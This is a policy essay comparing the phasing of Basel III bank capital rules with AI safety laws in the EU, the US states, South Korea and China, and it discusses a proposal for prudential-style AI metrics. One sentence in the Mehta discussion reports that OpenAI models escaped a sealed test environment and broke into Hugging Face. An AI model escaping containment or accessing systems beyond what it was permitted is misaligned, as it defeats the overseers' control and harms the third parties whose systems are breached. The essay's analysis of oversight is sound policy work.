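*The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), by the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, argues that banks should have far more equity and that long transitions are a mistake. A healthy bank can raise equity quickly by keeping its profits and selling new shares. If nobody will buy a bank's shares, it may be insolvent, and supervisors should find that out immediately. Weak banks have a reason to avoid new equity, because much of the benefit goes to their creditors, whose loans become safer. Given time, these banks will keep paying dividends with money that could have absorbed losses.

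The monitoring figures give this some support. In 2011 the large banks earned €356 billion after tax, and at the end of that year their gap was €374 billion. As a group they could nearly have closed it with one year's profits, though the profitable banks were not always the ones with the gap. The order of the timetable also looks odd from this point of view. The Committee designed the conservation buffer partly to stop banks from paying bonuses and high dividends while their capital deteriorated, as some had done, yet the buffer was the last part of the capital requirement to take effect.

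Defenders of long transitions reply that selling shares is expensive when many banks have to do it at once, shortly after a crisis. Banks that cannot sell shares on good terms will cut lending instead, and small firms without other sources of finance suffer most. The European exercise supports this, but banks there could comply by cutting loans only because the target was a ratio. Supervisors could have ordered each bank to raise a stated amount of new equity instead. The evidence suggests that four years was enough for the large banks, which took about that long, and that eight months in a crisis was too short, at least for a target that banks could meet by lending less.

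### Early compliance without a ratio

Investors could press banks to meet the requirements sooner because a capital ratio is a single published number and because investors lose money if a bank fails. Most AI safety duties have no such number. The harm from a dangerous model would also fall largely on people who hold no stake in its developer, so even a well-informed investor might not demand protection against it.

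AI companies have moved early where a duty was easy to meet and publicly visible. Several published safety frameworks before any law required it. Outside testing has been less reliable, as shown by reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. Investors can see that a company has a framework, but they cannot easily see how much testing it allowed or what the testers found.

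Of the five duties in the running example, protecting model weights comes closest to having a measure like a Basel capital ratio. RAND's five security levels already form a scale, which a safety case does not offer investors. An independent assessor could publish a company's level without describing its defences. Business customers and insurers have their own reasons to care about the result, and investors care because the weights are among a company's most valuable assets.

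A legislature could copy two features of Basel III without copying its length, by fixing the final requirement at the start and having someone publish each company's distance from it every six months. The imaginary bank with the 5% ratio would have looked healthy under the interim rules until 2017, but the Committee measured banks against the final rules and would have counted its gap from the beginning. A legislature could also introduce outside evaluation in the same stages as the leverage ratio. Evaluators would first run the tests privately, companies would then publish the results, and a pass mark would be set only once people knew how the scores behaved.

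### A proposal that borrows from Basel

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) tries to supply the missing numbers. "Macro-prudential" rules protect a financial system as a whole, while ordinary bank rules protect individual banks. Mehta applies this idea to models that AI companies use internally, because those are often the most capable and the least regulated. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialist teams. Mehta also translates six parts of the banking system into AI terms.

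| In banking | For frontier AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
| Buffers that rise during credit booms | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Standard public disclosures | Published computing use, test results and incident counts |
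| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit that can check companies' claims |

Three measures would serve as counterparts to the capital ratio. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies the computing power used in training by scores for the model's autonomy and reach, meaning how many users and systems it could affect. The second counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only query the model would count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to its internals would count as 300. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high compute-at-risk or low consistency would face tighter controls,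 such as isolation from networks, more audits and slower deployment.

Because the scores are multiplied, a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero, since it has almost no reach. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for the most capable models. This matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment. A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the autonomy and reach scores compare each model with the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If every company's models became more autonomous at the same pace, the autonomy scores would not change. A 7% capital ratio, by contrast, does not depend on how strong other banks are. Mehta partly makes up for this weakness by also tracking dangerous-capability tests and standard benchmarks.

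Companies would have a motive to game the measures, as banks did when they used their own models to lower their risk weights. Mehta suggests using standard scoring tables, publishing both the company's own score and the standard one, and bringing in outside auditors.

The proposal's controls would follow recent measurements over weeks to a few quarters, rather than a preset calendar like Basel's, and a dangerous test result could tighten them at once. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, which a law could later make compulsory.

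Mehta acknowledges three limits to the comparison. No accounting identity lets an auditor check a company's "AI capital", no market constantly reprices a lab's risk, and no one can rescue the system afterwards, as a central bank can by lending to banks in a panic. Mehta also raises the objection that such ratios could give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make bank ratios work. The answer is to treat the measures as unproven until exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, have tested them. Supervisors tested the leverage ratio for years before it became binding, but an AI company may replace its models several times during a trial of that length.

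## The order AI laws have followed, and where their dates slipped

Bank supervisors kept to their 2010 timetable for capital ratios until it ended in 2019. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, also set a timetable, but two years later the EU postponed the largest part of it. The Act is the fullest test so far of sequencing by risk and by difficulty, because it contains both easy and hard duties and sets a date for each.

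### What the EU brought in first

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses outright and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved, and most other systems face no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Parliament and the Council added it to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

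Most of the five duties in the running example appear in that separate chapter. The high-risk rules deal with other harms, such as a faulty program that unfairly rejects a job applicant. The main dates are now these:

- 2 February 2025: bans on eight practices.
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models, without fines for the first year.
- 2 August 2026: fines for breaches by makers of general-purpose models, and disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content.
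- 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026): duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software.
- 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027): duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The bans fit either order, because they covered practices that legislators considered a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights, and they were also the easiest duties to meet. A company complies by not doing something and needs no certificate to prove it. Examples in the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, include social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Even so, the Commission published its guidelines on what the bans cover two days after they took effect, and authorities could not fine anyone until the penalties chapter began to apply in August 2025.

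The later steps distinguish ordering by risk from ordering by difficulty more clearly. The disclosure duties for chatbots and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were both due to start on 2 August 2026, but only the disclosure duties did. The heavier duties, on uses the Act ranks as riskier, now start sixteen months later. Banks face both sets of duties. Software that assesses whether a person can repay a loan counts as high-risk, so lenders have until December 2027 to meet the duties for it. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, points out that they still had to start telling customers about chatbots in August 2026.

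### Why the standards were late

The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The Act leaves the definition of "enough" to harmonised standards.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. It wanted them by April 2025. The Act was still a proposal when the Commission made the request, and the final text came out fourteen months later, so the two bodies spent more than half of their allotted time working towards a law that could still change. In September 2024 they reported "significant delays".

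In April 2025 the standards bodies told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. It also gave the bodies up to two months to update their work plan, so they could have submitted the plan about a week before the finished standards were due. They missed this deadline too. The Commission may have been reluctant to put a realistic date in writing because that date would have shown that companies would get the standards too late to use them. A deadline that the standards bodies had already ruled out could not help a company decide when to start preparing.

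The committee gave its own account of the problem in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. It said the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and people from more than 20 countries had to agree on the content, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and charities. Interest was so high that many experts joined who had never drafted a standard. In September 2025, the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026, around or after the day the duties were due to start.

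Some of this slowness is hard to avoid. The Ombudsman, investigating a complaint about the standards bodies' transparency, noted that their choices would go beyond technical matters to include how much protection of fundamental rights is appropriate. For example, somebody has to decide how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men. Engineers can measure that gap, but they have no special authority to decide how large it may be.

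In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their process for delayed standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore come into use before objections to it were resolved. This approach accepts a weaker rule now and a better one later, but work on the successor begins as soon as the first version is published.

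The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, whereas Parliament's research service dates its publication to October. The dates mark different steps. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published a reference to it. Between these steps, the European Commission checks whether a standard matches the law, according to its *General FAQ*. Even the first standard therefore gained legal effect ten weeks after the duties would have begun.

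That standard describes how a company should run itself. The standards for what a system must achieve are further behind. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, was due out for public comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists January 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May. If the Commission takes three months to review the cybersecurity standard, as it did with the first one, companies will have it about eight months before the new start date. Another nine-month delay would use up all of that time.

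Missing standards only partly explain the delay. The law that postponed the duties also cites member states' lateness in setting up the authorities that would enforce them. Governments could have named regulators and hired staff without waiting for any research to succeed. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but those were not ready either. Readiness-first supporters can fairly argue that only time and work could fix the shortage of standards, but much of the remaining delay came from governments failing to do what they had promised.

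### Why the duties for general-purpose models started on time

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, as planned, although the Commission had still not requested standards for them by October 2026. Companies instead had a code of practice, published about three weeks before the duties began.

The code's strictest part applies to the most capable models. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer that signs the code writes a safety framework covering these dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework divides models into tiers by what they can do. At least one tier must be beyond any current model, and the developer has to estimate when its models will reach that tier. Signatories also report serious incidents, within two days if an incident has caused serious and irreversible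 disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The code was ready partly because fewer people had to agree on it. Independent experts wrote it at the Commission's invitation, and no national body had to vote. The duties apply to a small number of companies, several of which had already published similar frameworks. The Commission alone enforces the duties, so they did not depend on 27 governments setting up authorities. Companies had a year before they could be fined, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

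The code also lets each company define its own tiers and decide what safeguards belong to each, so the experts did not have to agree on a single threshold for everyone, which was the hardest question. A standard for hiring software can't leave the threshold open so easily, because a company that follows the standard gets a legal presumption of compliance, which would be meaningless if each company could choose its own pass mark.

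But the code gives weaker legal protection than harmonised standards. The Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool that developers can use to show compliance, but Parliament's research service notes that only the standards bring a presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign the code have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. A large developer with a legal department can manage without the presumption, but a small firm that sells exam-marking software would find it much harder. This is one reason a code of practice might not have kept the high-risk requirements on schedule.

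Whether the EU's order looks risk-first depends on which harm a person worries about most. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe from frontier AI might be fairly content, since the duties closest to that danger came into force early. But those duties came early because they were ready, and people more worried about discrimination have had to wait.

### The amendment that moved the dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Sources differ on when the EU adopted it. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation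 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone high-risk duties would have started. Companies had known the likely outcome since a provisional deal in May, but any that had planned for the original date had already done most of the work.

According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the Commission first proposed that the duties start a transition period after standards and common specifications became available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made the latest possible date the start date. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the aim was to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

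A trigger of this kind depends on how prepared the regulators are rather than on a model's capabilities. The duties would have started earlier if the work had gone quickly. But companies help write the standards, so one that wanted to delay the duties would have had a reason to slow the committee down. A fixed date removes that reason, and companies can plan around it, but the duties will not start before December 2027 even if every standard is ready by the spring.

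The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Further copies of the same model are exempt too. Each hiring or credit-scoring program that a company launches in the extra sixteen months can therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but other systems have no such deadline. Basel III handled the same problem better by setting its cut-off for old capital instruments on the day of the announcement. The EU set its cut-off at the start of the duties and then moved it later, which gives companies a reason to launch before it.

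The EU's timetable for the supporting measures is tight. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale. Member states should each have a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can try out systems, by 2 August 2027. The stand-alone duties begin three months after the template is due. For staffing, the law provides only that the Commission "should" give adequate resources to the AI Office, the unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and specifies no amount.

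One measure did add capacity immediately. For 18 months from July 2026, organisations that already certify products under other EU safety laws may, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI in those products. This gives them time to apply for full approval before the duties for such AI start in August 2028.

#### A new ban in the same law

The law that postponed the high-risk duties also added a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the law did. It prohibits anyone in the EU from selling or using AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

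Besides apps built for the purpose, the ban covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the company offering them lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators will judge what is adequate against the state of the art, with no harmonised standard to help them. The lack of a standard was a reason to delay the rules for hiring software, but legislators accepted it here, probably because the harm was obvious, had already affected many people and had few defenders. A fake nude image is also easier to recognise than a biased hiring program, which may take thousands of decisions to detect. Still, the ban suggests that a legislature can impose a duty before settling the details if it is determined enough.

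The omnibus also weakened one of the easiest duties to meet. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI systems had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support their staff's understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Legislators made this change after companies, especially small ones, complained about the burden.

#### Critics and defenders

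Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that delaying the requirements doesn't change them. Philip Haynes, a public policy professor, reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society groups objected for the opposite reason, seeing the changes as a retreat from hard-won rights. He also reports that big technology companies had lobbied for simpler rules and more time. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had argued that heavy regulation was holding back AI in industry.

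Raposo is right that the core duties stay in place, and the law firm Steptoe also notes that the amendment did not suspend anything that already applied. But "only" is a slight overstatement, because the omnibus simplified quality management for small companies, moved AI in machinery to a separate law and gave the AI Office new powers to inspect and fine companies.

The Commission defended the delay, as the final text does, on the grounds that starting without standards or authorities would have raised costs sharply and led to different rules in different countries. The text adds that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is true of the duties as written, but hard to accept for the sixteen months in which they do not apply. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still cover some of the harm, but the Commission's guide to the Act says that existing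 legislation is insufficient for the challenges AI brings.

Both claims can be partly right. Requiring thousands of companies to prove compliance with no agreed method would have produced a lot of paperwork of uncertain value. But the EU set a two-year preparation period in 2024, did not use it well, and then extended it to 40 months for stand-alone systems. Nothing in the new law prevents another delay, though a second postponement would be embarrassing.

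### California, New York and South Korea

American states began by requiring developers to publish their safety practices. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Three months was enough time to prepare because the leading companies already had frameworks. The law sets no minimum level of security for model weights, and developers must say whether they use outside evaluators but do not have to use any. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it.

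New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published frameworks, and it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a text closer to California's, without that ban. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

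In both states, the duties that survived were the ones companies could meet most easily. Legislators had voted for stronger duties, which the governors removed under industry pressure, so the outcome doesn't show that legislators preferred a readiness-first order. Such an order would also set a later date for the harder duties, and neither law does. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits.

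Almost all of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on a single date, 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product or service uses generative AI and label its output. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce the risks. Companies whose systems affect areas such as health care or lending must plan for risks and keep humans in charge. The act does not require outside testing before a model is released.

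South Korea's government delayed the penalties rather than the duties, promising not to impose fines for at least the first year. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Companies there therefore had to meet high-risk duties almost two years before companies in the EU do, but they had much less to lose if they failed. Comparing how the two groups behave in 2026 and 2027 could show whether a duty without fines makes companies prepare, which the EU's delay cannot show.

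China, by contrast, began with one of the harder duties. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before release, as Zhang and colleagues explain. An interim technical document followed in early 2024, and a national standard with concrete test criteria for 31 categories of risk came in April 2025. China imposed the duty first and wrote the detailed test afterwards, the reverse of what the EU decided to do for high-risk systems. The comparison is limited because the Chinese assessments mostly concern illegal or politically unwelcome content, which officials can judge by reading a model's answers, and provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A regulator that can refuse a registration without much risk of losing in court also needs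 a less exact standard.

### Plans in Washington

US federal policy so far consists of a voluntary accord and several bills. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with the White House in September 2026. Their outside auditors are due by 31 December, and the minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

This reverses the EU's sequence, though a one-month gap does little harm. It is doubtful that anyone can write useful standards in that time, since European committees needed more than three years to finish one on quality management. The January standards will probably be short and general, or adopt what the companies already do. They could still be a useful first version if someone is responsible for tightening them, but the accord is voluntary and the companies can leave it.

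None of the three main proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and establish the power to block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company's first duties would be relatively light. Schiff's MONITOR Act is a pure example of the risk-first order, because it starts with one of the hardest duties, approval before release. Its success would depend on how soon the new regulator could judge applications. A regulator that was not ready would have to either delay every release or approve models it did not understand.

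The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Its dates reflect both risk and difficulty, with the emergency halt available almost at once and most other measures after 18 months. There is a good argument for this order, because a halt needs little preparation and could prevent the worst harm. But officials must know there is an emergency before they can use the halt, and the evaluators who could tell them would arrive with the later measures. Until then, the government would rely on company reports or on an incident that everyone could see.

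Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The EU's experience suggests that 18 months may be optimistic too. In the United States, one federal agency could write the tests without the agreement of national bodies from dozens of countries, which would be an advantage, but its task would be harder because there is no agreed way yet to test a frontier model for loss of control.

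The table sets out how the dates stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | Date | Apparent reason for its place | Did the date hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Serious harm, and companies comply by stopping | Yes, with fines from August 2025 |
| EU: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Few companies, one enforcer and a code of practice | Yes, with fines from August 2026 |
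| California: frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Large developers already had frameworks | Yes |
| South Korea: labelling, risk management and human oversight | 22 January 2026 | One start date for nearly all duties | Yes, but without fines for at least a year |
| EU: telling users about chatbots and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Cheap and visible to users | Mostly; existing generators had until December 2026 to mark content |
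| EU: ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Obvious harm and strong public support | Yes |
| White House accord: safety teams, auditors and roadmaps | 31 December 2026 | Companies can act alone | Not yet due |
| New York: frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's law | Not yet due |
| White House accord: minimum control standards | 31 January 2027 | Somebody has to write them first | Not yet due |
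| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Depends on standards and national authorities | No, 16 months later than planned |
| EU: high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Also has to fit with existing product laws | No, 12 months later than planned |
| SAFE AI Act: most measures | 18 months after enactment | Evaluators and a regulator do not exist yet | Not law |

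## What happened when countries applied the same bank rules at different times

A government that has chosen a good order for its AI safety duties still has to decide whether to start before other countries do. If it starts early, its companies that compete abroad may lose business. The package of Basel bank rules that followed the capital ratios of 2013 to 2019 is useful evidence, because countries agreed on one start date but began years apart, and some have not begun. The earlier ratios are less useful because the largest banking centres adopted them on roughly the same schedule.

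### The rules and the agreed date

The Basel Committee finished this package in two parts. The first, in December 2017, limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models, which large banks had long used to set their risk weights. It revised the standard risk weights for loans and replaced banks' own models of operational risk (losses from fraud, failed systems or lawsuits) with a formula. It also added an "output floor", which means the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its models cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

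The second part, finished in January 2019, is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It covers the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold for trading, and it responded to banks' trading losses in the 2008 crisis. The old rules used "value at risk", the loss that a bank should exceed on, say, only one day in a hundred. The new rules use "expected shortfall", the average loss on the days when losses exceed such a threshold, which gives more weight to extreme losses.

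The trading book rules are the hardest part of the package to meet. A bank may use its own models only for trading desks that pass a test comparing the daily gains and losses in the risk model with those in the bank's pricing systems. Any market variable in the model that lacks enough real prices over 12 months adds to the capital requirement.

Both parts were due to start on 1 January 2022, but in March 2020 supervisors postponed them to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic. As with every Basel standard, each jurisdiction had to write them into its own rules.

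| Jurisdiction | Loans, operational risk and output floor | Trading book rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed date | 1 January 2022, moved to 1 January 2023 | Same |
| Japan | End of March 2024 for internationally active banks | Same |
| EU | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025, moved to 2026 and then 2027, with relief planned until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2027 for the standard method and 2028 for banks' own models |
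| US | Proposed in 2023, withdrawn, proposed again in March 2026; not final | Same |

### Which rules slipped most

At the end of September 2025, 33 months after the agreed start date, the rules on loans and operational risk and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). The trading book rules were in effect in nearly 40%. A related rule, on losses when the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, was in effect in nearly 70%.

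These percentages exaggerate the gap. The 27 include the EU and eight of its member countries, which all share one set of bank capital rules, so one EU decision changes a third of the count. Counting the EU once leaves 19 jurisdictions. By rough arithmetic, 13 or 14 of those (around 70%) had the rules on loans in effect, and about 10 (just over half) had the trading book rules. The trading book rules still come last, and the places without them included New York, London and the EU, where banks do much of the world's trading.

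In March 2026 the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the standards or would do so shortly. This newer figure is harder to interpret because it combines rules in force with rules still to come and doesn't separate out the trading book. If the EU and the UK start on 1 January 2027 as planned, the number of members with trading book rules could rise from about 10 of 27 to about 20. That rise would be a poor guide to how much capital banks hold, because the EU has arranged to cancel any increase in capital requirements that its banks would face under the rules.

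### How the delay spread

The EU had planned to bring in the trading book rules in two steps. A 2019 law made banks report what the new rules would require of them, so that supervisors could watch their preparations before the rules became binding. A second law, in force from July 2024, made the rules binding from 1 January 2025.

The second law also contained an escape clause, Article 461a, which requires the European Commission to monitor how other jurisdictions apply the trading book rules. If they deviate significantly, the Commission can postpone the rules by up to two years and soften them for up to three. Legislators limited the clause to trading because banks can easily sell wholesale products across borders.

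The European Commission used the clause in the month the law came into force, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains why. In June 2024 Canada and Japan had the rules in place, but the United States had neither adopted them nor made clear when or how it would. The Commission therefore moved the EU's date to 1 January 2026. In June 2025, after another year without progress in other major jurisdictions, it moved the date again to 1 January 2027, which used up the two years of postponement that the law allowed. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", according to the Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025).

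The UK's bank regulator also waited for the United States. In January 2025 it delayed the whole package by a year, to January 2027, to allow time for American plans to become clearer. It later delayed the rules for banks' own trading models by another year.

### The American proposal

American regulators had published a draft in July 2023. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as consistent with the structure of the Basel rules but stricter in several places, such as its risk weights for home loans. The draft would have raised capital requirements significantly, and banks and others strongly opposed it. The regulators withdrew it and proposed a replacement on 19 March 2026, 32 months after the first attempt. The government had also changed, so the draft's strictness doesn't explain the whole delay. Still, starting with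 demanding rules carries the risk that a draft well above the agreed minimum leads to no rule at all for several years.

The new proposal would stop the largest banks from using their own models for loans and operational risk, so an output floor would have nothing to limit there. Banks could still use models for trading, but without the floor. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the standard result would instead cap the requirement. The table compares the two rules for two imaginary banks, each with a standard result of 100. For simplicity, it applies the Basel floor to trading alone, although the real floor applies to a bank's total.

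| | Bank's own model | With the Basel floor | With the US cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Bank B | 130 | 130 | 100 |

The floor protects against a model that is too optimistic, while the cap protects the bank from one that is too cautious.

Jones Day reports that the proposal would still raise risk-weighted assets for market risk by about 20% compared with current American rules, and those for all trading-related business by about 31%. The overall capital requirement for the largest banks would fall by about 4.8%, or $42 billion, once changes to stress tests and to the surcharge for the most important banks are included. The Federal Reserve (2026) maintained that it could improve the framework without making banks less safe. Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's bank supervision when it issued the 2023 draft, cast the only vote against the proposal. He counted more than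 20 significant ways in which it fell below the Basel standard and warned of a "race to the bottom" abroad.

Regulators elsewhere had privately feared that the United States would abandon the trading book rules altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The US proposal instead left out the floor, which prompted calls in Europe to drop it there too on the day the proposal was announced.

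US regulators proposed no start date and asked the public to comment on timing. Without a deadline, banks' risk teams struggle to get the money and staff to begin (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed has scheduled that vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). In early December the American rule was therefore close to final, nearly four years after the agreed date.

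### Relief instead of another delay

By then the Commission could no longer postpone the rules, so in June 2026 it changed the requirements. The changes apply for three years from 1 January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They make the test of trading models a monitoring exercise with no effect on capital, reduce the number of real prices a bank needs for each market variable, and cut part of the standard calculation by 10%.

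The largest change is an optional multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise. Suppose two banks each need €1 billion of capital for market risk today, and under the new rules one would need €1.25 billion and the other €0.9 billion. The first bank can apply a multiplier of 0.8 and stay at €1 billion, while the second keeps its reduction. Together they then need €1.9 billion, compared with €2 billion before the reform and €2.15 billion under the new rules without the multiplier. So the EU's rules will start on a fixed date, but no bank has to hold more capital for market risk because of them until 2030. Banks that use the multiplier also have to keep running the old calculation, because its result sets the multiplier every three months.

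Before the US had finalized its rule, the Commission softened the EU's rules where other jurisdictions had already deviated or were "extremely likely" to. If the final US rule is stricter than the proposal, the EU will have softened its rules to match a US concession that was never adopted. The Commission plans to reassess its next steps in a report on the competitiveness of EU banks.

Some of the relief has little to do with competition. Several trading desks had trouble passing the model test even though their models may have been sound. The delay was useful in revealing this, as a trial period should, but it also slowed the market's preparation. The Commission explains that few banks anywhere had adopted the new models and that major jurisdictions were late, so the development of data services that would help banks find enough real prices "remains limited". Banks therefore face higher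 requirements than the designers expected, which became a reason for more relief.

### Why each country waits for the other

A small game with invented payoffs shows the incentive. Two countries each choose whether to apply a rule or wait. A country gains 2, after compliance costs, from making its own banks safer, and 1 when the other country's banks are safer, because crises cross borders. If only one country applies the rule, some trading moves to the other, so the country that applied it loses 3 and the country that waited gains 1. The gain is smaller than the loss because the risks move with the trading.

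| | Country B applies | Country B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A applies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **Country A waits** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both countries do best if both apply the rule, but neither wants to apply it alone. If country A thinks country B will apply it with probability *r*, A expects a payoff of 4*r* − 1 from applying and 2*r* from waiting, so applying is better only when *r* is above one half. Uncertainty about American plans in 2024 was enough to make waiting look sensible, even to a Commission that sincerely wanted the rule.

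The result changes if a country gains more from attracting the business. If the country that waits gains 3 instead of 1, it gets 4 while the other applies the rule, more than the 3 it would get by applying it too. Both countries then wait, whatever they expect the other to do, and both end up with 0. This is the race to the bottom that Barr warned about. In the game, countries switch to waiting when the gain reaches 2, so much depends on how much business moves when rules differ and how much the receiving country values it.

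The EU and the UK had tied their dates to those of the United States, but the United States did not hurry. In theory Article 461a should have helped, because a country that promises to match the other removes the reward for waiting. The choice becomes 3 for applying together or 0 for waiting together. But the US timetable seems to have depended mainly on a domestic argument about how much capital American banks should hold, which the payoffs in the table leave out.

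### The case for waiting, and what Japan paid

The Commission's defence is that going first would have handicapped European banks because clients can easily switch. Suppose a client wants a derivative for which a European bank needs €1.3 million of capital and an American bank €1 million. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than debt, as in the central bank economists' example from 2010, the European bank's costs are €30,000 a year higher. The client may well choose the American bank, in which case Europe loses the business and the same risk has less capital behind it.

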